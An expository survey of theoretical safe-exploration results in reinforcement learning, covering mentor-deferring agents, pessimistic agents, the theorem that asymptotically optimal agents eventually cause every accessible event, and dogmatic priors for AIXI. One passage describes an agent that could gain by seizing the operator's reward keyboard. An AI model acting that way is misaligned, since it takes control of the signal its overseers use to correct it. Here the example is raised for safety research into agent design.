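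Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero and Mentee's value is at least the mentor's in the limit:

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty}\left[V^{\mathrm{Mentee}}_\mu(h_{<t})-V^{\mathrm{mentor}}_\mu(h_{<t})\right]\geq 0$$

The true environment and the mentor's policy must both be among the candidates, and both priors must have finite entropy. The second result also requires a bounded horizon, as Inq does. Geometric discounting meets this condition.

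As with Inq, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the expected gain from deferring goes to zero. Mentee then learns to predict accurately what would happen over any fixed number of steps if the mentor took over. Because the horizon is bounded, its estimates of the mentor's value also become accurate. Mentee also learns to predict the results of its own policy. If the mentor's policy were still better, Mentee's estimates would show this, and it would change its behaviour.

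The guarantee compares both values from the history that Mentee has produced, so it has the same gap as asymptotic optimality. At the first step, $k$ can only be 0, so the terms add up to at most $\pi^2/6-1\approx 0.645$. In front of the two doors, Mentee therefore chooses for itself with probability at least 0.355, whatever $\eta$ is. If it does so and its prior favours the wrong world, it walks through the wrong door. The mentor would also get nothing starting behind that door, so the theorem still holds. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that only Mentee's exploration is safe, and that poor generalisation could still lead it to destruction while it exploits.

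Mentee was tested on a 10 by 10 grid like the one for Inq, with the same discount factor and planning depth, but with traps added. The reward dispensers were at least five moves from the start. A trap gave a reward of −30 at every step forever, and each cell had a 0.2 chance of containing one. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee's candidate mentors chose evenly among some set of allowed moves in each cell, which gives $15^{100}$ possible policies, or about 391 bits to learn.

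Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. The paper plots average reward over time but does not list final scores. The other learners explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on 6.7% of steps, with a reported margin of 2.5 percentage points. Deferring also limited Mentee's reward, because the mentor sometimes led it away from a dispenser and Mentee was slow to return. Only Mentee had access to someone who knew where the traps were, so the agents were not equally informed. The experiment shows that Mentee can use a poor player's knowledge of danger without copying the poor play.

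### Planning for the worst plausible case

Mentee can still make a fatal move of its own. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, address this with an agent that distrusts its own plans. It ranks candidate environments by posterior weight and takes them from the top until they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the total. It then follows the policy that does best in the worst of them:

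$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}_t}V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})$$

The pessimistic agent uses this minimum where Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent uses a maximum. Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent again relies on a mentor. At each step it samples an environment and a mentor policy from its posteriors and calculates the policy's value in that environment. It defers to the mentor if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random positive margin, or if its worst-case value is zero, which means that every plan might be ruinous.

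Suppose that lever A pays 0.5 and lever B always pays the same amount, which is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0.1 otherwise. With $\beta=0.95$, the agent considers both possible payoffs of B and pulls A. If it is sure that the mentor would always pull B, and the margin is uniform between 0 and 2, it defers with probability $0.3\times 0.25=0.075$ per step. After deferring once, it knows what B pays. It then pulls B itself if B pays 1, and otherwise stays with A and does better than its mentor.

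For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the agent's value is at least the mentor's in the limit, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results require that discounting is geometric, that the true environment and the mentor's policy are among the candidates, and that the rewards the agent receives stay above some positive level.

Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. Let $E$ be such an event, and let $\mu_E$ be a copy of the true environment $\mu$ in which all rewards are zero once $E$ has happened. Write $c_E$ for the ratio of their prior weights, $w(\mu_E)/w(\mu)$. Then the probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time, over its whole life, is at least

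$$1-\frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}$$

Until $E$ happens, the agent's observations cannot distinguish $\mu_E$ from $\mu$, so the ratio of their weights stays at $c_E$. The weight of $\mu$ is unlikely to fall far below its prior value, so if $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the agent always has $\mu_E$ on its list. Any policy that brings about $E$ at once then has a worst-case value of zero. The agent chooses another policy, or defers if every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

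The candidates must include $\mu_E$. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by admitting every environment up to some level of computational complexity. Nobody has to describe $E$ to the agent, or even recognise it when it happens. With $w(\mu)=0.01$ and $c_E=0.1$, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=0.99999$. If the mentor acts alone for long enough to raise the weight of $\mu$ to 0.5, $\beta=0.9995$ is enough.

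In an informal example, a human operator rates the agent's work by typing its reward at a keyboard. The agent's observations fit both the hypothesis that the reward measures the operator's satisfaction and the hypothesis that it is whatever number someone types. A Bayes-optimal agent could gain by seizing the keyboard to find out which is true. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would judge this plan by the first hypothesis, under which it would earn little reward. Cohen and Hutter call the argument a plausible motivation and do not claim it is conclusive.

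### Delegation in finite worlds

Kosoy measures regret from the start and against the best possible policy, so walking through the wrong door counts in full. In return, the world must be a Markov decision process with finitely many states, and the agent must have a finite list of hypotheses that contains the truth. Each hypothesis describes both the environment and the mentor, whom Kosoy calls the advisor. In every state, the mentor must satisfy two conditions:

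- It never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value the agent can still attain.
- It takes an action that is optimal in the long run with probability greater than $\varepsilon$.

Such a mentor may perform poorly. In a bandit, no pull is fatal, so even a mentor who pulls levers at random qualifies if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would have high regret, so it must learn to act for itself.

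The agent plans by Thompson sampling. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis it has not yet dropped as too improbable. If so, the action is safe, because the mentor never takes a fatal one. Otherwise the agent delegates to the mentor. Neither of the two doors is one the mentor would take under both hypotheses, so the agent delegates once and then knows which world it is in.

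The agent's normalised regret is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and with high probability the number of times it delegates is at most of order $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For $\gamma=0.9999$, these are 0.1 and 10 if we ignore the other factors in the bounds, but those factors are large. With ten hypotheses, four actions, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and about ten points at stake in a non-fatal mistake, the regret bound is informative only when $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds about 350 million steps, even if we set its unspecified constant to 1. The designer must also choose the agent's settings in advance for a particular discount factor.

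### Learning from similar situations

Plaut and colleagues do without a prior over environments. They assume instead that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Let $\mu_t(x,y)$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$ if the agent takes action $y$ in situation $x$, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. *Local generalization* requires that, for some constant $L$,

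$$\left|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\right|\leq L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The product of these probabilities over $T$ steps is the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret is the mentor's chance minus the agent's, and Plaut and colleagues want total regret to go to zero, not only regret per step. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only from seeing what the mentor does.

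This assumption is not enough. Suppose the situations are random points between 0 and 1, a range divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe. The other carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the section's edges to $L/20{,}000$ in the middle. The mentor always takes the safe action, but its choice in one section gives no information about the next. An agent that has asked about very few sections must guess in the others and is wrong about half the time. With $L=1$, its average risk is about 0.0000125 per step. Over a million steps, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million, while the mentor's is 1. In general, if the fraction of steps on which an algorithm asks for help goes to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1.

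Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy comes from a known class simple enough to learn. In one version, the class must have a finite *VC dimension*, which limits how many situations can have every possible combination of correct actions under policies in the class. Situations must also not be too concentrated in any small region. To keep mistakes rare, the algorithm keeps a weight for each policy in a finite approximation of the class and lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the mentor. It asks for help at random moments and also, to keep each mistake small, when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the algorithm has chosen.

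Suppose one number describes each situation and the agent runs for a million steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the agent asks for help about 100,000 times and makes about 100 mistakes, each of which adds at most 0.0001 to the risk, so the total regret is about 0.01. When $n$ numbers describe each situation and the agent runs for $T$ steps, regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions is of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. With ten numbers and a million steps, regret is about 0.52 and the agent asks for help on about 72% of steps. That share falls to 10% only after $10^{42}$ steps.

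The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could both avoid catastrophe and earn reward in a world with irreversible actions. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* shows that it can. The world is a Markov decision process that may have infinitely many states and no way back between them, and the agent gets a single attempt. The agent and mentor start from the same state and then follow their own paths, so an agent that enters a trap is still compared with a mentor who may have avoided it. Under local generalization and standard learning assumptions, regret against the mentor and the number of questions both grow more slowly than $T$.

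The proof shows that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe across the whole class of problems also earns nearly as much as the mentor. It separates the loss from ending up in worse states from the loss from taking worse actions. Regret grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. After a million steps, this is about 0.03 per step in one dimension and 0.53 in ten, again ignoring constants and logarithms. If the mentor is mediocre, the agent has no guarantee of doing better. Kosoy's agent does have that guarantee, but its regret bound depends on a finite list of hypotheses.

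### Keeping a way back

An agent without a mentor can still hold back. Moldovan and Abbeel's *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* restricts the agent to policies that let it return from wherever it goes, and among these favours the ones that explore most. A rover following this rule would cross an unknown plain but not roll down a slope that might be too steep to climb again. The method works with most existing algorithms that reward exploration with a bonus. It explored better than classical methods in the paper's experiments, one of which used Martian terrain.

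To judge whether it can get back, the agent needs beliefs about places it has not visited. As Plaut and colleagues note, Moldovan and Abbeel obtain these by Bayesian inference, and their method has no regret bound. Its safety therefore depends on the prior, and a rover whose prior treats a crater as a shallow dip will drive into it.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) relies on different knowledge from the designer, who must supply a set of states known to be safe. The agent starts in this set and moves outward only through states and actions that it can show to meet a safety constraint. It also makes sure that it can get back. The method needs less computation than Moldovan and Abbeel's, but it applies only to deterministic worlds with finitely many states.

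Reversibility is also an imperfect stand-in for safety. The rule forbids both of the two doors, including the one that leads to endless reward. Moldovan and Abbeel describe their exploration method as guaranteed safe but potentially suboptimal.

### When the mentor makes mistakes

If the mentor is careless, an agent that matches the mentor is careless too. A mentor with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe at each step avoids catastrophe for a million steps with probability 0.37, and an agent with zero regret does no better. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if none exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Their bounds include rates, so one can also calculate how quickly an agent with an imperfect mentor becomes unsafe.

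Kosoy's guarantee requires more of the mentor, who must never take a fatal action. The agent treats an action as safe if every remaining hypothesis gives the mentor some chance of taking it. If those hypotheses all include even a tiny chance that the mentor accidentally steps off a cliff, the agent will treat stepping off the cliff as safe.

The pessimistic agent's safety theorem doesn't cover the mentor's own actions. Once the mentor has caused an accident, that accident has a precedent, and the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent will avoid repeating it.

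### Dangers the mentor does not recognise

A mentor can avoid a danger without being able to recognise it. Cohen and colleagues think that in complex environments people avoid some disasters only because the sequences of actions that lead to them are long and unfamiliar. A supervisor who watched the agent and vetoed bad moves might let such a sequence through, but would never produce it when acting in the agent's place. Cohen and colleagues therefore have the mentor choose actions, although they agree that a veto is better where the mentor can recognise every risky action.

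This protects the agent only while the mentor is acting, so Mentee could still devise a dangerous plan of its own. The pessimistic agent is protected in this case, but its protection is weakest for events that are hard to describe. If the prior favours simple environments and $E$ adds 20 bits to the description, $c_E$ is about one in a million. Even with $w(\mu)=0.5$, a 99% guarantee then requires $\beta$ to be within about five billionths of 1.

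If a new situation is as strange to the mentor as it is to the agent, the mentor can only guess. Following a bad guess adds no regret, because regret is measured against the mentor. Two situations may also look alike but require opposite actions, in which case the agent sees no reason to ask. Plaut and colleagues reply that local generalization only has to hold in some numerical description of the situation, which can include much more than physical position. The agent doesn't need to know this description, but it needs a reliable measure of how unfamiliar a situation is. They also prove that some assumption of this kind is necessary. If any departure from the mentor's choice could be fatal, the agent would have to make no mistakes at all, which is impossible in general even when the policy class has finite VC dimension.

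### When caution prevents learning

An agent may never learn about actions that its mentor doesn't take. If the mentor in the bandit always pulls lever A, the pessimistic agent with $\beta=0.95$ has no reason to defer and never finds out whether B gives a reward of 1. It would pull B only if it were more than 95% sure that B was better. Kosoy rules out this case by requiring the mentor to have some chance of taking the best action in every state.

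Cohen and Hutter report that an earlier experiment by Gaskett found extreme pessimism more harmful than helpful. Their own agent is guaranteed to match its mentor at every level of pessimism below 1, but their proof that it can do better covers only a simple example. In that example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and one with reward 1/2. The agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run, however pessimistic it is.

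They argue informally that a 99% pessimistic agent should outperform a human mentor in complex environments. The agent should be able to exploit any pattern that its observations make more than 99% certain, and they think people very often miss such patterns. Outperforming the mentor is the main advantage they claim over an agent that simply imitates its mentor. Nobody can test this claim directly on a powerful agent yet, because the calculations are feasible only for very simple classes of environments.

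Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising a child. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that it can recover from its mistakes, which might break an arm but not a neck. By the time the child is on its own, it should know enough to judge which unknown things are too dangerous to investigate. Cohen and colleagues suggest that artificial agents may need something similar. Plaut and colleagues doubt that a protected training period can be enough, because a sufficiently general agent will still meet new situations afterwards. They want it to keep asking for help, though less and less often.

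## Does enough exploration always end in disaster?

A theorem in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* led Cohen, Catt and Hutter to design Mentee. It concerns a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment with no way to get near-maximal reward forever. With probability 1, the agent makes every event either happen or become inaccessible. This includes its own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed or *incapacitated*, meaning no longer able to reach destruction.

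Theorists already knew that learners with low regret in worlds without traps will fall into traps in worlds that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement, and the theorem shows that learners that meet it face the same danger.

### What the theorem assumes

Suppose a robot often passes an unlabelled switch. Flipping it gives no reward and has a 1% chance of causing an explosion that destroys the robot. "Standing at the switch" is a *context*, a set of histories that a program can recognise. A context can recur any number of times, even though no history occurs twice in a general environment.

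An event is *accessible infinitely often* if there are a context, a computable policy, a number of steps $k$ and a probability $\varepsilon > 0$ such that:

- the context occurs infinitely often in the agent's history;
- each time it occurs, following the policy for $k$ steps would cause the event with probability at least $\varepsilon$, independently of earlier attempts.

The robot can't make the explosion inaccessible just by avoiding the switch. If it keeps returning to a charging station 100 steps away, the station can serve as the context, and the walk to the switch becomes part of the policy.

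The theorem allows different definitions of destruction. An agent could count as destroyed if all its later rewards are 0, or if its actions no longer affect its observations and rewards. Cohen and colleagues also suggest counting it as destroyed if there is a probability above 0.9 that a particular person at a computer terminal would judge from its history that it had been destroyed.

The *No Heaven assumption* rules out near-maximal reward forever in the true environment $\mu$. With probability 1,

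$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}V^{\pi}_{\mu}(h_{<t})<1$$

The agent may still receive a reward of 1 infinitely often. For example, if rewards alternate between 1 and 0 and $\gamma = 0.9$, its value never exceeds 0.53. The assumption fails behind the good door in the two-door example, where every step gives a reward of 1. An agent there can stop exploring because it cannot do better. Cohen and colleagues add that Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explore thoroughly enough to end in the same disaster even without this assumption.

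### Why the agent must try everything

The main step is a lemma about strongly asymptotically optimal agents. For any computable deterministic policy, any context that occurs infinitely often and any number of steps $m$, with probability 1 such an agent follows the policy for $m$ consecutive steps from that context infinitely often.

Suppose a trial lasts one step, and the robot flips the switch seven times and then never again, although it keeps passing the switch. A second environment could be identical to the true one except that the eighth flip starts a reward of 1 at every step forever. As in Orseau's proof, this second environment is computable, and the robot behaves the same way in both as long as it doesn't flip the switch again.

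In the copy, the best attainable value at the switch is 1. Under the No Heaven assumption, the robot's own value stays below 1 by some margin, so it falls short of the best value by at least that margin every time it passes the switch. It passes the switch infinitely often, so it is not strongly optimal in the copy. The same argument works for any other number of flips, so there can be no last flip.

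The argument extends to longer trials by induction. Suppose a trial means holding the switch down for three steps. By the previous case, the robot must hold it down for two steps infinitely often. If it completed only seven trials, then in the copy where completing the eighth brings endless reward, it would be one step away from that reward infinitely often and let go each time.

Strong asymptotic optimality requires the robot to do well in each of these copies, even if it considers them extremely improbable and its past trials give it no reason for hope.

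To prove the theorem, we assume that an explosion stays accessible infinitely often. The robot then carries out the dangerous policy infinitely often, so we can select infinitely many trials that do not overlap. Its probability of surviving $N$ of them is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to zero as $N$ grows. At a risk of 1% per trial, this bound is about 37% after 100 trials and 0.004% after 1,000.

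### Agents that are optimal only on average

Cohen and colleagues also state a version for weakly optimal agents, whose average shortfall goes to zero. This version requires a context to occur *regularly*, meaning that the share of steps at which it occurs stays above some positive level in the long run. Every event then either happens or stops being regularly accessible. A switch that the robot passes only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is not regularly accessible.

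The proof works for one-step trials but has a gap for longer ones. It shows that the agent cannot *regularly* be one step short of a new trial. The next step, that the agent is there only finitely often, doesn't follow, because weak optimality allows the agent to be there infinitely often but ever more rarely.

An example shows that the gap matters. Let $\gamma = 0.9$, let action $\beta$ give a reward of 0.95 and action $\alpha$ a reward of 0, and let two $\alpha$ actions in a row destroy the agent. Consider an agent that takes $\alpha$ with probability $1/t$ at step $t$ but always follows it with $\beta$. If it ever sees anything other than the expected rewards, it switches permanently to BayesExp, which is weakly optimal. In this environment the agent never destroys itself, although it could at any time.

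This agent is weakly optimal in every computable environment. If a single $\alpha$ led to something better at more than a vanishing share of steps, the agent would discover this through its occasional trials. If only the second $\alpha$ in a row led to something better, starting the pair would be worth at most $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$, less than the 0.95 from always taking $\beta$. The agent can therefore lose value only immediately after a single $\alpha$, and those steps become increasingly rare.

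The result changes if $\beta$ gives a reward of only 0.5. A pair of $\alpha$ actions might then be worth 0.9, so the agent has to keep trying it. In general, the weak version holds for a trial of $m$ steps if the agent's value stays below $\gamma^{m-1}$ by some margin. For an agent with a value of 0.5 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the weak version holds for trials of up to 69 steps.

### Certain ruin with no date

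The theorem gives no estimate of when disaster will happen. Suppose an agent makes a trial at step $t$ with probability $1/t$, and each trial has a 1% risk of destroying it. The agent makes only about 14 trials in its first million steps and has about an 87% chance of surviving them. Its chance of survival falls to 37% only after roughly $10^{43}$ steps. Destruction is certain in the end, but the expected time until it happens is infinite.

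Other agents would meet disaster much sooner. Kim and Lee's agent, AIQI, never stops making random moves. At the earlier setting, it takes an action it rates as inferior about once in 2,000 steps. If each such action carries a 1% risk of destruction, AIQI lasts about 200,000 steps on average. Kim and Lee propose the same kind of exploration for Self-AIXI, another agent that predicts the value of its own actions.

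### Inaccessible does not always mean incapacitated

If destruction has become inaccessible to an agent, the agent might be locked in a cell, but it might also be safe. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for reasons that have little to do with incapacity in the ordinary sense. For example, someone might remove the switch, or the robot might travel ever farther from it, so that no fixed number of steps is always enough to get back.

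The risk per trial might also shrink as the robot improves its equipment. If successive trials carry risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, no fixed $\varepsilon$ applies to all of them, and the robot has a 50% chance of surviving them all.

The theorem also applies to good events. Suppose the robot alternates between flipping the switch and trying an experiment that has a 2% chance of leading to permanent protection against explosions. It must eventually obtain the protection or lose access to it, just as it must with the explosion. The probability that the protection comes first is about two thirds. The theorem therefore shows that an agent can't face a recurring danger forever without the danger eventually occurring, if its probability stays above some fixed level. It doesn't show that thorough exploration always ends in disaster.

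What counts as destruction is also unclear. If an agent arranges for a copy of itself to run on another machine, one might say the agent survives even if the original receives nothing from then on.

### Whether a smaller class of worlds helps

The proof requires a class of environments that contains the copies in which one more trial leads to reward forever. An agent that can exclude these copies does not need to repeat the trial endlessly. A finite class always excludes most of them, because there is one copy for every possible number of trials.

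The remaining copies can still be enough to ruin the agent. Suppose the class contains every environment with a program up to some length, and the true environment's program is short enough that a counter and a ten-bit number can be added within that limit. The class then contains copies for about 1,000 different numbers of trials, so the agent must make about 1,000 trials if it survives that long. At a 1% risk each, its chance of survival is again about 0.004%. In an even smaller class, the first trial may be fatal, as the two-door example shows.

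In the online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a reader objected that we know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so we do not need such exhaustive exploration. Cohen replied that we are only "pretty sure" of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force us to choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction. He compared the cautious option to slowing science in certain areas. His argument that we must choose is convincing, but the theorem guarantees ruin only for an agent that takes even very far-fetched possibilities seriously.

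Another commenter proposed judging an agent against the best strategy in a class of strategies too simple to encode the ideal answer. The commenter admitted that the obvious classes, such as all polynomial-time algorithms, include algorithms that pick the ideal answer by luck.

Tolerating a small permanent shortfall lets an agent stop exploring only if it is already doing well. If the agent may stay up to 0.1 below the best attainable value, it can stop exploring once its value stays above 0.9. An agent with a value of 0.5 must still try everything, because it could gain 0.5 in the copies.

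### Using the same argument in favour of caution

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, start from the theorem and propose an agent with the opposite incentive. The lemma relies on a possible reward higher than any the agent now earns. The Golden Handcuffs agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its candidate environments also allow a reward of $-L$, where $L$ is large. Once it expects good rewards, the little it could gain from trying something new is far smaller than what it could lose.

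As with Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, the candidates include worlds that behave normally until some new event $E$ and then turn bad, here by giving a reward of $-L$ forever. If the agent's best plan has an estimated value of $-1$ or less, it hands control to a mentor. A mentor also takes over at random for exploration, with probability $t^{-1/3}$ at step $t$, and stays in control for $\ln t/(6(1-\gamma))$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this exploration takes up about 70% of the agent's time after a million steps and about 4% after a trillion.

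Let $K(E)$ be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises $E$. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L\geq 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a certain constant $C$, the agent's own plans never cause $E$ before a mentor has caused it. They also prove that the agent comes to do about as well as its best mentor would from the same position, except on a vanishing share of steps. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's earlier pessimistic agent, theirs can have several mentors, and its performance guarantee includes a rate.

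A larger $L$ strengthens the safety guarantee but weakens the bound on the agent's shortfall, which grows with $L^2$. If we ignore $C$, protection against an event with a 20-bit description requires an $L$ of about a million. At that value, one term is enough to make the bound uninformative for the first $2\times10^{38}$ steps, though the agent may learn much faster than the bound guarantees. The agent also cannot tell good novelties from bad ones, so it may be unable to achieve anything that no mentor could have. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that more capable or adventurous mentors would help, if their safety can be verified.

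### How the four views respond

The theorem does not apply to a Bayes-optimal agent, because such an agent need not be asymptotically optimal. It can stop exploring, which fits the remark by Genewein and colleagues that both too much and too little exploration can be suboptimal. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes a bandit in which a Bayes-optimal agent behaves differently from one that explores by Thompson sampling. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in risky worlds the better lever also sometimes gives −1,000.

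Suppose that an agent knows which lever gives a reward more often, that half of all worlds are risky, and that each pull of that lever in a risky world has a 1% chance of catastrophe. The lever's expected reward is then −4.3. A Bayesian agent that maximises its next reward avoids it. Thompson sampling pulls it whenever it draws a safe world, however large the possible loss. At first, this happens half the time. The paper uses this bandit to illustrate the benefits of planning for the worst case over a set of possible probabilities.

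Defenders of asymptotic optimality can accept the theorem, since asymptotic optimality does not guarantee survival. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* suggests a common remedy for AIXI's failure to become optimal, which is to add exploration such as Thompson sampling. But if Cohen and colleagues are right about how thoroughly Thompson sampling explores, adding it also exposes AIXI to every danger that stays accessible.

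If all mistakes are recoverable, the theorem is harmless. The agent still tries everything infinitely often, but no event can permanently stop it from earning good reward. Cohen and colleagues think their result partly justifies assuming that mistakes are recoverable, because a learner's prospects are so bleak otherwise. They also warn that algorithms designed under this assumption may fail catastrophically in real environments. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* raises a similar objection, giving the example of a robotic vehicle that cannot make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards.

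Those who favour mentors no longer require the agent to try everything. In the online discussion, Cohen summarised his view as "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it" and recommended leaving exploration to a person or another trusted party.

### What would settle the matter

It is an open question whether every guarantee for general environments that is stronger than matching a mentor forces the agent to try everything. Ebtekar and Cohen improve the guarantee for agents with mentors but still measure success against the mentors. Kosoy's stronger guarantee covers only worlds with finitely many states.

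The answer also depends on how the risks in the world change over time. If the risks of all future trials add up to less than 1, an agent has some chance of surviving even if it explores forever. For example, if the total risk is 1% in the first year and halves each year after that, the agent's lifetime risk is below 2%. If the risk stays at 1% per year, ruin is eventually certain.

An agent can't distinguish these cases from a record of safe trials alone. Suppose the risk per trial is constant but unknown, and the agent initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 1,000 harmless trials, the probability it assigns to surviving another 1,000 is only about one half. To be more confident, it needs to know something about where the danger comes from.

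## Can the agent's prior be trusted?

The prior determines whatever a record of safe trials leaves open. For pure prediction, the choice of prior matters little. Suppose a predictor weights its candidates by simplicity and has to guess, bit by bit, a sequence that some program prints. It makes at most as many errors as the shortest such program has bits. That length depends on the *reference machine*, the universal computer on which the programs run, but changing the machine adds at most a constant, the length of a program that simulates the old machine on the new one.

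*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI is not protected from a bad prior the way a predictor is. A predictor sees every bit regardless of what it guessed, so it discovers its errors. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a bad prior can keep it from ever taking the action that would reveal a mistake.

### A prior that enforces a policy

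Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however foolish, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Each environment $\nu$ has a twin $\rho_\nu$, which behaves exactly like $\nu$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. Once the agent departs from $\pi$, the twin gives a reward of 0 forever. AIXI's list already contains every twin, because a program for $\nu$ and a program for $\pi$ are enough to compute it. Only the weights have to change. The *dogmatic prior* moves a share $1-\varepsilon$ of each environment's weight to its twin and leaves the environment with the remaining $\varepsilon$. If $\xi$ is the original mixture and $\rho$ the corresponding mixture of twins, the new mixture is

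$$\xi'=\varepsilon\,\xi+(1-\varepsilon)\,\rho$$

While the agent follows $\pi$, an environment and its twin assign the same probability to everything the agent sees. Bayes' rule therefore multiplies both weights by the same factor. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the odds between $\rho$ and $\xi$ start at 99 to 1 and are the same after a billion steps.

If the agent has followed $\pi$ throughout a history $h$, continuing to follow it has value $V^\pi_\xi(h)$, because $\pi$ has the same value in each twin as in its original. Deviating from $\pi$ has value 0 in the twins and at most 1 in the other environments, so its overall value is at most $\varepsilon$. So whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h)>\varepsilon$, the only optimal action is the one $\pi$ prescribes.

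In the bandit where lever A pays 0.5 and lever B pays 1 with probability 0.3, trying B was worth 0.615 at a discount factor of 0.9. Under a dogmatic prior for "always pull A", it is worth a hundredth of that, about 0.006, and the agent would try B only if A paid less than about 0.003. Yet one pull of B would be enough to correct the prior, because any reward the agent then received would refute every twin.

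Orseau's theorem shows that under every prior, AIXI falls short of optimal behavior in some environment. A dogmatic prior can make it fail even in the simplest bandit, before its first experiment. Leike and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, but whose prior keeps it following a chosen policy. If that policy gets every third bit right, the agent averages 1/3 per bit, which is worse than guessing at random. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this, because when it is nearly sure that the policy's next guess is wrong, it expects almost no reward from following the policy and has little to lose by deviating.

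The construction also works for whole policies. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 459 steps carry 99% of the total weight. There are finitely many histories of that length, and the policy has a positive value after each of them, so some $\varepsilon$ lies below these values. With that $\varepsilon$, AIXI copies the policy for 459 steps, so its value is within 0.01 of the policy's in every environment.

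Other Bayesian agents can be manipulated in the same way if their candidate worlds include some with permanent losses. This is true even if the real world has no traps, because the threat exists only in the agent's beliefs. An agent that considers only ergodic Markov decision processes is safe if its horizon grows without limit, because none of these candidates can be a twin that gives zero reward forever.

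### Priors that make choice pointless

The *indifference prior* works on agents with a finite lifetime of $m$ steps, after which rewards have no weight. Suppose there are two actions. The altered reference machine reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key. It runs the rest of the program on the ordinary machine, but swaps the agent's action for the other one at each step where the key has a 1. All keys have equal weight, so whatever the agent does, the environment is equally likely to receive any sequence of $m$ actions. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

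With a lifetime of one step, this amounts to believing that a fair coin toss decided which door is which. Experience doesn't help over longer lifetimes either, because learning about one bit of the key gives the agent no information about the next. If the agent lived beyond step $m$, its choices would begin to matter again.

Leike adds a prior that disables AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation of AIXI. AIXItl acts on a policy only if it has found a proof that the policy does not overstate its own value. The prior is defined by an altered machine that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic alongside each computation, and would report an impossibly high value if it found one. If arithmetic is consistent, the machine gives the same outputs as it did before the change. But arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so AIXItl never verifies any policy and has none to choose from.

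### What is left of AIXI's optimality

Pareto optimality seemed to hold whatever the prior. A policy is *Pareto optimal* in a class of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal if the class contains all computable environments.

Suppose that a policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then choose differently after some history $h'$ that both can produce. A "buddy environment" replays the observations and rewards in $h'$, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes $\pi$'s action and 0 forever otherwise. $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$ in this environment, which contradicts the assumption. The buddy environment is computable even if $\pi$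 is not, because its program needs only one finite history and one action. Leike's thesis extends the proof to policies that randomise, by rewarding an action that $\pi$ takes with higher probability than $\tilde\pi$ does.

An agent that always pulls the worst lever is thus Pareto optimal. The definition lets a single contrived environment veto any comparison, so the obvious repair is to weight the environments. This leads to the measure of intelligence that Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a formal version of the ability to achieve goals in many environments:

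$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi)=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,V^\pi_\nu=V^\pi_\xi$$

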